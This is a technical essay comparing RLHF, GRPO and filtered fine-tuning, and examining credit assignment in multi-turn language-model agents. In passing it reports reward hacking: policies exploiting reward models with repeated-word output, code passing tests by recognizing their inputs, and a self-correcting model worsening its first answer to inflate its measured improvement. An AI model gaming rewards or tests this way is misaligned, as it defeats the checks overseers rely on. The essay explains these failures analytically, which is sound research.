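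He expects this to fail for two reasons. A position that people like may not be a winning one. Worse, in his view, a reward model with billions of parameters will accidentally give very high scores to some positions unlike any it was trained on, and the optimizer will find them. He sees the same problem in language models. After enough training, a policy may answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly. The trainer can add such texts to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds others. RLHF therefore has to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

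Karpathy still considers RLHF useful. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, so comparisons capture human judgment that written examples miss. If the reward model is good enough to detect invented facts, RLHF can also train the policy not to guess.

People in this debate often conflate four complaints about RLHF: that the model has no environment to explore, that it makes only one decision, that the reward is a stand-in for human approval, and that the update looks like supervised learning. Karpathy's hypothetical AlphaGo helps to separate them. It still has a board, an opponent and a long series of moves, and its reward model scores positions, so it could get a reward after every move. Karpathy expects it to fail even though it is a full MDP with frequent rewards.

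| Complaint | AlphaGo | AlphaGo with a preference reward | Language model with RLHF | Language model with a true measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment to explore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One decision per episode | No | No | Yes, as a bandit | Yes, as a bandit |
| Reward is a stand-in for approval | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Update resembles supervised learning | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
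| Karpathy's verdict in 2024 | Real RL | Would fail | Barely RL | Real RL, if someone can build it |

Only the row about the reward matches his verdicts. That row is the same for the bandit and the token-level MDP, because both give a response the same total reward. A response that the reward model scores too highly therefore gets the same inflated reward even when the trainer treats each token as a separate action.

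### Whether there is anything to explore

Panchenko (2024) makes the complaint about the environment most clearly, in *RLHF without RL*. He regards RLHF as at best a contextual bandit, but he is more concerned about where its information comes from. In most reinforcement learning, an agent learns about the world by acting in it, whereas in RLHF the policy writes a text and a frozen reward model scores it. The only information new to the language model is in the human rankings, and the reward model was trained on those before policy training began. Panchenko concludes that RLHF is closer to supervised learning, and that DPO's success is unsurprising because it fits the same rankings directly.

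This account of the basic loop is correct unless the trainer collects new comparisons along the way, as Karpathy describes for patching a reward model. But as a test of what counts as reinforcement learning, it would exclude too much, including AlphaGo's self-play. AlphaGo's simulator contained only the rules of Go, which its programmers already knew, and its opponents in self-play were versions of itself. Playing those games worked out the consequences of the rules but added no information beyond them.

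A reward model's weights determine which of 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses it would score highest, but nobody knows which ones those are until a search finds them. Sampling from a policy is such a search, similar to working out the consequences of the rules of Go. Those consequences are exactly what a Go player needs to know, but the consequences of a reward model's weights include all of its mistakes. So this complaint is ultimately about the stand-in reward.

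An automatic pass-or-fail check on the answer does supply new information at each attempt, but at most one bit. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt, for a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

### Karpathy on verifiable rewards

Karpathy wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. He attributed this to the difficulty of finding an objective reward for tasks such as summarizing an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

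Since then, training on verifiable rewards has become routine. Karpathy's remarks over this period are less consistent than his original post. In 2025 he called himself "bearish on reinforcement learning" and described its reward functions as "super sus", as The Decoder reported. He still preferred it to supervised fine-tuning, expected its use to grow, and hoped for training in interactive environments where a model can see the results of its actions. That November, in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, he argued that a model can learn a task well if it can practice in an environment that can be reset, makes many attempts practical, and scores each attempt automatically.

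By December he was describing verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* contrasts this stage with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, which take relatively little computation. He writes that training can continue for much longer because the new rewards are "non-gameable", and that it has used computation that laboratories had intended for pretraining. In April 2026 he gave the same reason for the rapid progress of coding models, since unit tests either pass or fail, while writing is much harder to judge.

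"Non-gameable" is too strong. A program can pass its tests by recognizing the test inputs, and a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Karpathy himself had complained earlier that year about rewards that are easy to game. But an answer key is much harder to game than a reward model, which is enough to explain the longer training runs.

This newer training has the same decision problem as RLHF. The policy still receives a prompt, generates a response and gets one reward at the end, often with GRPO as the optimizer. If the single step made RLHF "barely" reinforcement learning, the same would be true of training on checked answers.

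Of Karpathy's four hard cases, tests can now handle much of the Java translation. The joke is about where it was.

### Silver and Sutton on experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to the accuracy of human judgment, as Karpathy does, but also to its timing. In RLHF, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call "prejudgement". An expert might approve a health plan that doesn't work, or reject one that would have worked. A policy trained on such approval cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate, which limits what it can learn.

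They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterward, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result, or the strength of a material. Human feedback can be grounded too, as when someone who has eaten a cake reports how it tasted, rather than an expert giving an opinion of the recipe. They also want agents to learn over months or years in one continuous stream instead of in short, unconnected episodes.

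Their example of what can be achieved by learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton say that RLHF "side-stepped the need for value functions" by relying on human experts. Taken literally, this is wrong about InstructGPT, whose PPO training included a value function, the critic. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the value of what happens in the world after the response ends. A doctor who compares two health plans estimates how each would turn out, as a value function would. The reward model learns to imitate that estimate, while PPO's critic only predicts the reward model's score from a partial response.

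The token-level MDP doesn't answer this complaint, since its last state is the end of the text. A grounded reward doesn't require an MDP either. If a system suggests one cake recipe and receives one rating after the cake is made, the problem is a contextual bandit with a grounded reward. The request for long streams of experience does require more than a bandit, because a bandit can't represent an action today that improves rewards next month. Silver and Sutton still count RLHF as reinforcement learning. They call it "human-centric RL" and complain that it leaves out the field's best ideas.

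Their case for a ceiling is more convincing for science than for much of what people ask of chatbots. If a user wants a tactful email, a reader's reaction is fairly close to the real goal. They also keep a role for human judgment. In one of their designs, a network combines grounded signals into a reward, and user satisfaction adjusts how it combines them.

### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

*RL in Name Only?*, by Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues at Arizona State University, is the most detailed treatment of the complaint about supervised learning, and it covers training on checkable answers. They identify two "structural assumptions" in the token-level MDP that DeepSeek-R1 made popular. The first is that a state is just the list of actions so far. The second is that the reward arrives only at the end and the trainer divides it evenly among the tokens. They argue that these assumptions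 turn the MDP into a contextual bandit and GRPO into a form of supervised fine-tuning.

The reduction begins with GRPO's objective, which averages a clipped, advantage-weighted term over the tokens of each response and subtracts a KL penalty. It then takes four steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty, which other researchers had found to make little difference.
2. Assume that every importance ratio is inside the clipping range, so clipping does nothing.
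3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since all tokens in a response share it.
4. Separate the right answers from the wrong ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, all right answers to a prompt have the same advantage, A⁺, and all wrong ones have the same advantage, A⁻.

For G responses, with T_i tokens in response i, this leaves:

(1/G) · [ A⁺ · Σ_{right} (1/T_i) · Σ_t w_t + A⁻ · Σ_{wrong} (1/T_i) · Σ_t w_t ]

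Filtered iterative fine-tuning is an older and simpler recipe. The model answers each question several times, a checker removes the wrong answers, the trainer fine-tunes the model on the rest, and the cycle repeats. If the trainer also makes the wrong answers less likely, the update has the same form as the expression above.

The remaining difference is in the weights. If a fraction p of the answers is right, GRPO's advantages are:

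A⁺ = √((1 − p)/p) and A⁻ = −√(p/(1 − p))

In the earlier example of one right answer in four, these were 1.73 and −0.58. The fine-tuning method uses 1 and −1 for every prompt.

None of the four steps uses the assumption about states. The reduction depends on equal credit and yes-or-no rewards, so it would also hold for a robot if every movement in a successful attempt got the same positive weight.

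### What the experiments found

Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning on right answers only, on wrong answers only, and on both. In every case the model being trained wrote the answers. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They also tested models trained on GSM8K on the harder MATH-500. The scores are percentages:

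| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without KL | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.07 | 55.87 | 55.19 | 51.71 | 55.27 | 55.72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.67 | 78.24 | 76.87 | 74.98 | 76.04 | 76.37 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.05 | 37.73 | 42.43 | 44.01 | 0.00 | 37.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.09 | 71.43 | 70.82 | 53.57 | 0.00 | 65.89 |
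| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 75.13 | 84.59 | not run | 81.95 | not run | 83.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 0.01 | 55.96 | not run | 56.92 | not run | 54.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 40.80 | 34.00 | not run | 48.60 | not run | 49.40 |

Two larger models were also trained with PPO, which gives each token its own advantage. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 82.4 with GRPO, 81.9 with PPO and 83.7 with fine-tuning on both kinds of answer. Qwen3-8B scored 92.1, 91.8 and 91.5 with the same three methods. With about a thousand test problems, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the differences are too small to show that any method is better.

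The DeepSeek result is less informative than it looks. The model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for math, scored 0.07% before training, although DeepSeek had reported about 83% on the same test. It was almost certainly giving its answers in the wrong format, and all three methods may have done little more than teach it the correct format.

The methods' results diverged on Countdown. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 5.5 points higher than fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers. Without a KL penalty, GRPO led by 4.9 points, which is the fairer comparison because the fine-tuning methods have no such penalty. The standard error of this difference is about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs, so the gap is probably real for these two trained models, but another pair of runs might give a different result. The smaller Qwen model did best when trained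 only on right answers.

*RL in Name Only?* describes both GRPO's lead on Countdown and its deficit on MATH-500 as slight. But on MATH-500, fine-tuning on both kinds of answer beat GRPO by 15.4 points, and GRPO left the model worse than it began. The MATH-500 result could be due to one bad run, but either way, "comparable" is a fair description only of the GSM8K results and a loose one for the rest.

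### The same update under another name

Suppose the tests had all been ties. Would GRPO then be supervised learning? The arithmetic of policy gradients suggests a different reading. If p is the probability of a right answer to a prompt, its gradient is:

∇p = E[ 1{right} · ∇log π(y | x) ] = −E[ 1{wrong} · ∇log π(y | x) ]

Here 1{right} is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and 1{wrong} is the reverse. The two averages are equal because ∇log π averages to zero over all the policy's responses. Training toward right answers and training away from wrong ones therefore each give the REINFORCE gradient for a reward of 0 or 1. Doing both doubles that gradient, which gives the REINFORCE gradient for rewards of +1 and −1.

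In the two-token example, where only AA is right, the average gradient for the first-token logit of A is 0.125 from the right answer alone, 0.125 from the three wrong ones alone, and 0.25 from all four. The fine-tuning in the experiments probably didn't match this example exactly, since Samineni and colleagues report that it shares GRPO's length bias, but it is much closer to REINFORCE than to ordinary fine-tuning. They also add importance ratios, clipping and filtering, so their method includes almost all of GRPO.

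This explains why training only on wrong answers did so well on GSM8K. The policy wrote those answers itself, so lowering their probability raises the probability of the other answers it tends to write, some of which are right. The result would be hard to account for if the method were really supervised learning, because a list of wrong answers doesn't teach arithmetic.

The same calculation suggests why it failed on Countdown. If 1% of answers are right, training on the wrong ones has the same average gradient as training on the right ones but about 100 times the variance. Nearly every sample makes a wrong answer less likely without identifying a right one.

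Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, put several of these methods in one family. Each increases some rising function h(p) of the probability of a right answer, and the methods differ in how strongly they weight each prompt. With many samples per prompt, clipping and length division aside, the weights are:

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
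|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 · arcsin √p | 10.1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the average right answer | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |

For a single question, all three have the same goal. Over many questions, they differ in how much weight they give the hard ones. A model that could answer every question correctly would be the best policy under all three. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one, and compare the dispute between GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing over which of two standard loss functions is better for classification. The weights could still matter in practice, since no real model gets everything right. GRPO's extra weight on hard questions may have helped the larger Qwen model on Countdown, where the model got almost no answers right at the start.

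They also write that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, "with the catch" that the model generates the outputs itself. This is most of the difference between the two fields. Supervised learning needs someone to supply the right answer, whereas the policy in RLHF or GRPO has to produce a good answer before it can learn from it. As the policy improves, the answers it learns from also change.

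Cai instead attributes the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning to the policy-gradient update, which divides by the probability of the sampled token and so reinforces rare successes more strongly. But supervised learning also uses the gradient of a logarithm, so it has the same division. The two differ, again, in who wrote the text. Cai's argument about DPO is stronger. He rewrites its gradient as REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, times a weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. DPO thus uses the same two rewards as the fine-tuning method, but it is more reasonable to call DPO supervised because it normally takes its responses from a fixed dataset.

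### Equal credit and single steps

The definition of an MDP does not specify how to divide credit. PPO uses the same prefixes, tokens and final reward as GRPO but gives every token a different advantage. Equal credit is therefore a design choice in GRPO and cannot show that the underlying problem is degenerate.

Giving every action the same final reward is also a respectable choice. AlphaGo's policy network first imitated human games and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. In that second stage, every move in a game got the same reward, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If this makes a method fine-tuning in disguise, the objection also applies to AlphaGo, which Karpathy uses as his example of real reinforcement learning.

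The fact that a whole response can be called one action also does little to settle the question, because any problem with predictable transitions can be redescribed this way. For example, solving a Rubik's cube is a valid contextual bandit if the scramble is the context, a complete list of turns is the action, and the reward is 1 if the cube ends up solved. Describing the problem this way doesn't make the cube any easier to solve.

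Critics of the token-level view found that PPO's token-level credit assignment gained nothing in their own tests, and they reasonably argue that it should have helped if the sequential structure mattered. This is hard to dispute on GSM8K, but the answers there are short and the models solve most of the problems, and a learned value function helps least under those conditions. Wei and colleagues found that PPO beat GRPO by several points on long terminal tasks with small batches, and Kazemnejad and colleagues improved results on math by using better estimates of prefix values.

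*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) offers a more ambitious defense of equal credit, and argues that training without a critic still passes value-like information backward. Through attention, a transformer computes its output at each position partly from the internal vectors at earlier positions. During training, the gradient from a late token flows back through these connections and changes how the network processes earlier tokens. If text were continuous instead of discrete, this backward signal would on average equal the gradient of the value function. Sampling blocks part of the signal at each token, and the paper bounds the missing part by a quantity proportional to the square root of the policy's entropy there. A trained model's entropy is low for most tokens, so the bound is small for them.

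It is an interesting account of why such training can work, but it has problems as an answer to the critics. The bound is loosest at tokens where the policy spreads its probability over several options, which is where credit matters most. Supervised fine-tuning also sends gradients back through attention, so this can't be what makes GRPO reinforcement learning. Asadulaev and colleagues also overstate the puzzle they set out to solve, that theory predicts failure without a learned critic. Giving every token equal credit produces the right gradient on average, so theory predicts noise rather than failure, and larger batches reduce that noise.

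### What the model can already do

*RL in Name Only?* also concludes that current methods may be refining abilities the pretrained model already has rather than adding new ones. This doesn't follow from the reduction, because the REINFORCE update can also train a network that starts from random weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether the update teaches a language model anything new.

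Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran a small, tightly controlled experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce the exact "life is like a box of chocolates" quotation and varied how likely each model was to write it at the start. The reward was 1 if the quotation appeared and 0 if not, with a penalty for rambling. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of writing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Models that the researchers had trained to avoid the quotation also failed.

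The gap between success rates of 3.5% and 0.5% matters because a group of eight responses has about a 25% chance of containing at least one success at the higher rate, but only about 4% at the lower. GRPO learns nothing from a group with no success. Likewise, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model in the Countdown tests scored zero before and after training, with both GRPO and fine-tuning.

Go programs can learn by playing copies of themselves, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the number of moves. One side always wins, so even a terrible player gets a useful signal from every game. A language model gets no such signal from a math problem if it fails every attempt.

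Clay and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no reward with one based on edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn a text into the target. They report that with a sufficiently informative reward of this kind, models can learn behavior they almost never produced before. They make the same argument for a math problem from a 2025 competition, using a judge that gives partial credit for five elements of the solution.

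The edit-distance reward is a single score for the finished text, so this is a contextual bandit in which a model learns something new. The earlier reward had held the model back because it gave near misses and nonsense the same score. The result is limited evidence about discovery, because measuring the distance to a sentence requires already knowing the sentence. Real tasks rarely come with such a reward. A reward model does at least give different scores to different bad answers, which may make RLHF easier to start than training on hard problems with a pass-or-fail check, even though RLHF has to stop sooner.

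Clay and colleagues also looked at random rewards, which other researchers had found could improve the math scores of Qwen models. *RL in Name Only?* takes that finding as a sign that exact advantages don't matter much, but its own fine-tuning method depends on a checker that correctly labels every answer, and random rewards provide no such labels. The average gradient from random rewards is zero, so any change must come from accumulated noise or from details such as clipping. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, random rewards on a narrow set of math prompts could help a model that already tended to answer them correctly, but on a broad set they made the model less certain and less capable.

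### What the name is supposed to mean

By the usual definitions, RLHF is reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton define the field as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error, through interaction with an environment. RLHF fits this definition if a prompt and a scorer count as an environment, since the policy tries responses and adjusts to their scores. Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto also introduces its first learning methods on bandit problems. Panchenko says RLHF isn't RL, but he describes it as "single-step, immediate-reward RL" and concludes only that it isn't *online* RL.

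The best objection to calling RLHF "reinforcement learning" is that the name misleads people, even if RLHF fits the definition. The name suggests a program that starts with little help and keeps improving past its teachers, but in RLHF the reward model stops being reliable before the policy gets that far. People may also assume that training identified which steps of an argument were good, when GRPO only rewarded correct final answers. Samineni and colleagues are right that the gains they measured came from "on-policy exploration and outcome-based filtering rather than temporal credit assignment".

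Calling RLHF supervised learning would also be misleading, because it would suggest that the data are fixed, that somebody knows the right answers in advance, and that the model can't learn to produce high-reward nonsense such as "The the the the the". This kind of reward hacking is a familiar failure of reinforcement learning, and supervised learning on good examples has no equivalent.

The case for the sequential view also gets stronger as tasks get longer and in conversations, where someone other than the model writes part of the text. Clay and colleagues note that famous successes of reinforcement learning in games involved roughly 250 to 3,000 actions per episode, while a conversation of several turns can easily exceed 10,000 tokens.

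## Conversations and tools: when the environment is real

When a language model writes alone, each token changes the text in a fully predictable way, but users and tools add replies that the model can't predict with certainty. For example, it can't predict exactly which products a search on a shopping website will return or how a user will answer its question. The criticism that RLHF has no environment to explore therefore doesn't apply in these settings.

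A turn is one complete output from the model, and the reply to it is an observation. Replies can be random, since a web page may change between visits and a program may time out. An early action affects what the model reads later, so a poor search can spoil every step that follows. Part of the state may also be hidden. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives the example of a database that the model sees only through the results of its queries. Such a problem is a partially observable MDP, in which the policy has to act on the history of outputs and observations because it can't see the full state.

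### Turns and tokens

The same interaction forms a decision process at two levels. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, describe the token-level process as embedded in the turn-level one:

| Element | Turn level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy observes | The history so far | The history plus the unfinished output |
| Action | One complete output | The next token |
| Transition | The environment adds its reply | Append the token; after an output's last token, the environment adds its reply |
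| Reward | Often zero until the final turn | The same reward, at the output's last token |
| Horizon | The number of turns | The number of tokens the model writes |

With only one turn, the turn level is the contextual bandit from earlier sections.

Let H_k be the history before turn k, a_k the model's output and o_k the reply. The probability of a whole interaction is:

π(a₁ | H₁) · p(o₁ | …) · π(a₂ | H₂) · p(o₂ | …) · …

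Nobody may know the environment's probabilities p, and they may depend on hidden state, but they still drop out of the policy gradient.

The loss therefore covers only the tokens the model generated, which include its reasoning, tool calls, questions and answers. The reasoning is included because the model chose those tokens and they affect what it does next, even though the environment never receives them. User messages, search results and error messages are observations. The trainer keeps them in the model's context but multiplies their loss terms by zero, which is called masking. Without masking, a successful attempt would also train the model to predict the web pages it had retrieved, and the model might start to invent search results instead of calling the tool.

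The importance ratio also leaves out observations, because the environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. If the loss divides by length, the length should count only the model's tokens, because otherwise a long web page would shrink the update.

### What a clarifying question is worth

Suppose a user at a company with two servers asks how to restart "the server", and is equally likely to mean either one. If the model answers at once, it picks the right server half the time. If it first asks which one, its final answer is right 90% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and asking the question earns nothing. The policy currently asks 20% of the time.

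| First output | Reward for this reply alone | Advantage | Average final reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| Ask | 0 | −0.40 | 0.9 | +0.32 |

A bandit trained on single replies learns to stop asking. A turn-level value function corrects this because it gives a value of 0.9 to the history that contains the user's clarification. The value of an output a is then:

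Q(H, a) = r + E[ V(H′) ]

Here r is the reward for the turn, and H′ is the history after the environment replies. If Q serves as the reward, each turn becomes a contextual bandit problem whose reward accounts for later turns.

Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters can hardly judge whether the question will help without seeing the user's reaction and the model's next answer. Q also depends on the policy, so a rating collected for an early version of the model may be wrong for a later one. If the model ignores the clarification and still guesses, asking is worth only 0.5, no more than answering at once.

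### Restarting an interaction

VinePPO can restart from any prefix by feeding the text back to the model. In an interaction, the text alone may not be enough to restart from the same point. Suppose a shopping agent has put a lamp in its cart, and the trainer wants ten continuations from there. If the trainer restores the text but not the cart, all ten may fail at checkout for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

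The trainer has to restore the cart as well. For a coding agent, this means saving the files and the state of any running programs at each turn. A simulated user is easier to restore if it is another language model, because its state is its instructions plus the conversation, but a real person can't be reset.

Hidden state also limits what a trainer can learn from old logs. Suppose support staff restart a server when a warning light is on and wait when it is off. The problem always goes away, and the log doesn't mention the light. It may be that restarting always works and waiting fails when the light is on, or that waiting always works and restarting fails when the light is off. The log fits both possibilities equally well. Zhang uses a similar example to prove that a text log may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt.

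The problem is less serious for a policy that learns from its own attempts. Such a policy never sees the light and can't react to it, so its choices are random once the text is fixed. Comparing enough of its attempts therefore gives the right answer on average.

Several recent methods restart interactions from intermediate turns. *RTPO* (2026) runs several attempts from the same turn and compares their outcomes. *TreeHCA* (2026) also branches partway through, because ordinary samples may contain few alternatives at the turns that decide the outcome. GiGPO avoids restarts by comparing actions from different attempts that reached the same state. This works best where states recur often, as they do in small simulated worlds.

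### One reward for the whole interaction

If the trainer can only restart the environment from the beginning, it can run several attempts at the same task, score each at the end, and give every model token in an attempt the same advantage. This is the usual way to extend GRPO to many turns. Under the earlier conditions, the gradient estimate is still correct on average, even when the environment's replies are random and some of its state is hidden.

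This update would also teach the model to ask about the server, since attempts that begin with the question average a reward of 0.9 and the others average 0.5. The bandit in the example went wrong because its reward covered only one reply, and a single reward for the whole conversation would have been fine.

Giving every action in an attempt the same reward makes the training signal noisy. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt fails because of a mistake at turn 3, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty. Zhang estimates at one point that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio for each action roughly 100 times worse, but later says that no universal multiplier for length exists. The later statement is safer, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the turns interact.

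Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, saw GRPO training collapse abruptly on two multi-turn tasks, WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They blame the environment's randomness and the equal credit given to every turn. Equal credit can contribute to the collapse only by adding noise.

The number of turns can also affect normalization. The version of GRPO in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) counts each attempt's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. If a success takes two turns and a failure takes eight, the mean is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the advantages are 2 and −0.5 instead of 1 and −1.

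### Early experiments

ArCHer trains both levels together. A critic learns Q for complete outputs, and the policy then learns token by token with REINFORCE. This is much like RLHF, except that the reward at the end of each output is the turn's advantage, Q(H, a) − V(H), instead of a reward model's score.

Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer with GPT-2 on a game of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, in which each turn without a correct guess lost one point. Token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer outperformed GPT-3.5, a much larger model used with prompting alone.

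The hundredfold gain combines the effects of turn-level credit and data reuse, because ArCHer's critic reused old games while PPO discarded them after each update. Reuse mattered, since training became unstable when the critic could draw on only the latest 48 games. Token-level values still helped in a game that called for longer questions, where adding a baseline for each prefix within a turn improved results by a large margin.

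Shani and colleagues used preferences instead of computed rewards, but the preferences came from a language model, Gemini Ultra, rather than from human raters. A teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model without knowing how the student liked to learn. For single-turn RLHF, Gemini Ultra compared two replies at the same point in a conversation and was asked to consider their effect on the whole conversation. For multi-turn RLHF, it compared complete conversations, and training included a value function that made one prediction per turn.

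Multi-turn RLHF won 82.0% of comparisons against single-turn RLHF with a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 54.8% with a 770-million-parameter model. The researchers' own method, MTPO-τ, replaces the fixed reward model with comparisons between conversations generated by the policy being trained. It beat multi-turn RLHF 86.1% of the time with the larger model and 71.2% with the smaller one.

They also tried a single-turn method that continued the conversation from both replies and compared the endings. The comparison should capture the value of a clarifying question, but the method did about as well as asking the rater to predict the effect. They suggest that such estimates become biased as the policy changes.

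These results are good evidence for judging whole conversations, but weaker evidence for turn-level values, because the multi-turn methods changed both the feedback and the credit assignment. The experiments did not include a bandit-style update on whole-conversation scores, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

### Turn-level credit in 2025 and 2026

Turn-PPO predicts one value before each output and gives all tokens in that output the same advantage. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the critic easier to train. In a token-level process, most steps add one token, but the step after an output adds a block of text from the environment, and they expect a critic to learn poorly from this mixture.

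Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine the two levels. Their critic predicts one value per turn and another at every token the model writes, skipping observations. Each token's advantage is:

A_turn + α · (A_token − average A_token in the same output)

The turn sets the average credit for an output, and the token term spreads it unevenly within the output. They compared this with other methods on Sokoban, using a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images, and on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The success rates, in percent, were:

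| Method | Unit of credit | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempt | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | Attempt and turn | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO | Token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | Turn and token | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO by 10 to 49 points, but it also clips whole outputs instead of single tokens, so better credit assignment may not explain the entire gap. Its lead didn't extend to every task. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Turn-PPO did better on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, with 94.3%, but token-level PPO did better on WebShop, with 74.8%. VETTA scored 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, where it was less than a point above the 75.2% originally reported for GiGPO.

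The error bars in these experiments come from repeatedly sampling one trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. An ablation of VETTA on WebShop suggests that this variation could be large. When the policy used only turn advantages, success was 68.0% if the critic learned only turn values and 59.8% if it also learned token values. When the policy used only token advantages, having the critic learn turn values as well as token values raised success from 44.8% to 67.4%. The full method reached 72.8%, but another training run might shrink or reverse its lead.

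VETTA's token term also, in effect, adds a reward for outputs that the critic rates highly early on, which its description doesn't suggest. Chen and colleagues set γ and λ to 1 across tokens, so all tokens in an output have the same return, and subtracting the average removes it. This leaves the critic's average prediction over the output minus its prediction at that token. The average depends on which tokens follow, so it isn't a valid baseline. The added reward may help training, but it changes the average gradient, and the token term has a weight of 3 on WebShop.

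The critic could be small. Keeping only two of its 28 layers cut its median computing time per step from 152.0 to 19.7 seconds on ALFWorld and from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds on WebShop, and success rates rose.

The rewards in these experiments came from automatic checks, as did those in the terminal tasks where Wei and colleagues found that a critic helped most with small batches. Evaluations also mainly measure whether the agent finishes the task, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, so a higher success rate does not show that an agent has learned to ask better questions.

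### Discounting across turns

Discounting is easier to justify across turns than across tokens, because each turn may take up a user's time or cost money, and users sometimes leave. If 5% of the remaining users leave after each turn, a reward that needs k more turns arrives with probability 0.95ᵏ. The expected reward is the same as if every user stayed and rewards were discounted by 0.95 per turn.

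In the server example, a discount of 0.95 per turn lowers the value of asking from 0.9 to 0.855, still well above 0.5. Asking remains the better choice until γ falls below about 0.56. Discounting by 0.95 per token would make the choice depend on the question's length. If the final answers were equally long, a five-token question would be worth 0.70 and a fifteen-token question 0.42, so the policy would learn to ask only if the question could be short. VETTA sets γ to 0.95 across turns and 1 across tokens.

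*GEM* (2025) shows the effect in a game where a model guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Lower discount factors led to shorter games and pushed the model toward binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

A trainer could add this incentive to GRPO by multiplying the final reward by γ once for each turn, as Ayoub and colleagues did for reasoning tokens, so the paper goes too far in saying that the two are incompatible. The problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts succeed and one takes an extra turn, their rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 0.95. After normalization, the slower success gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed.

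Some systems use γ for other purposes. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write and revise GPU programs, and scores every version. It credits each turn with its own score plus the discounted scores of later versions. Over eight turns, γ = 0.4 worked best. At that value, a version three turns later adds only 6.4% of its score, which limits how much credit a weak draft gets for later repairs.

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), γ controls how much the first of two answers counts. At γ = 0, the reward was the improvement from the first answer to the second, and the model often increased it by making the first answer worse.

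Shorter interactions are preferable because they save users' time and reduce the risk that they leave, but that is no reason to neglect early turns. With γ at 0.95, the usual calculation gives the first of 64 turns only 4% of the final reward. Discounting the attempt as a whole avoids this problem.
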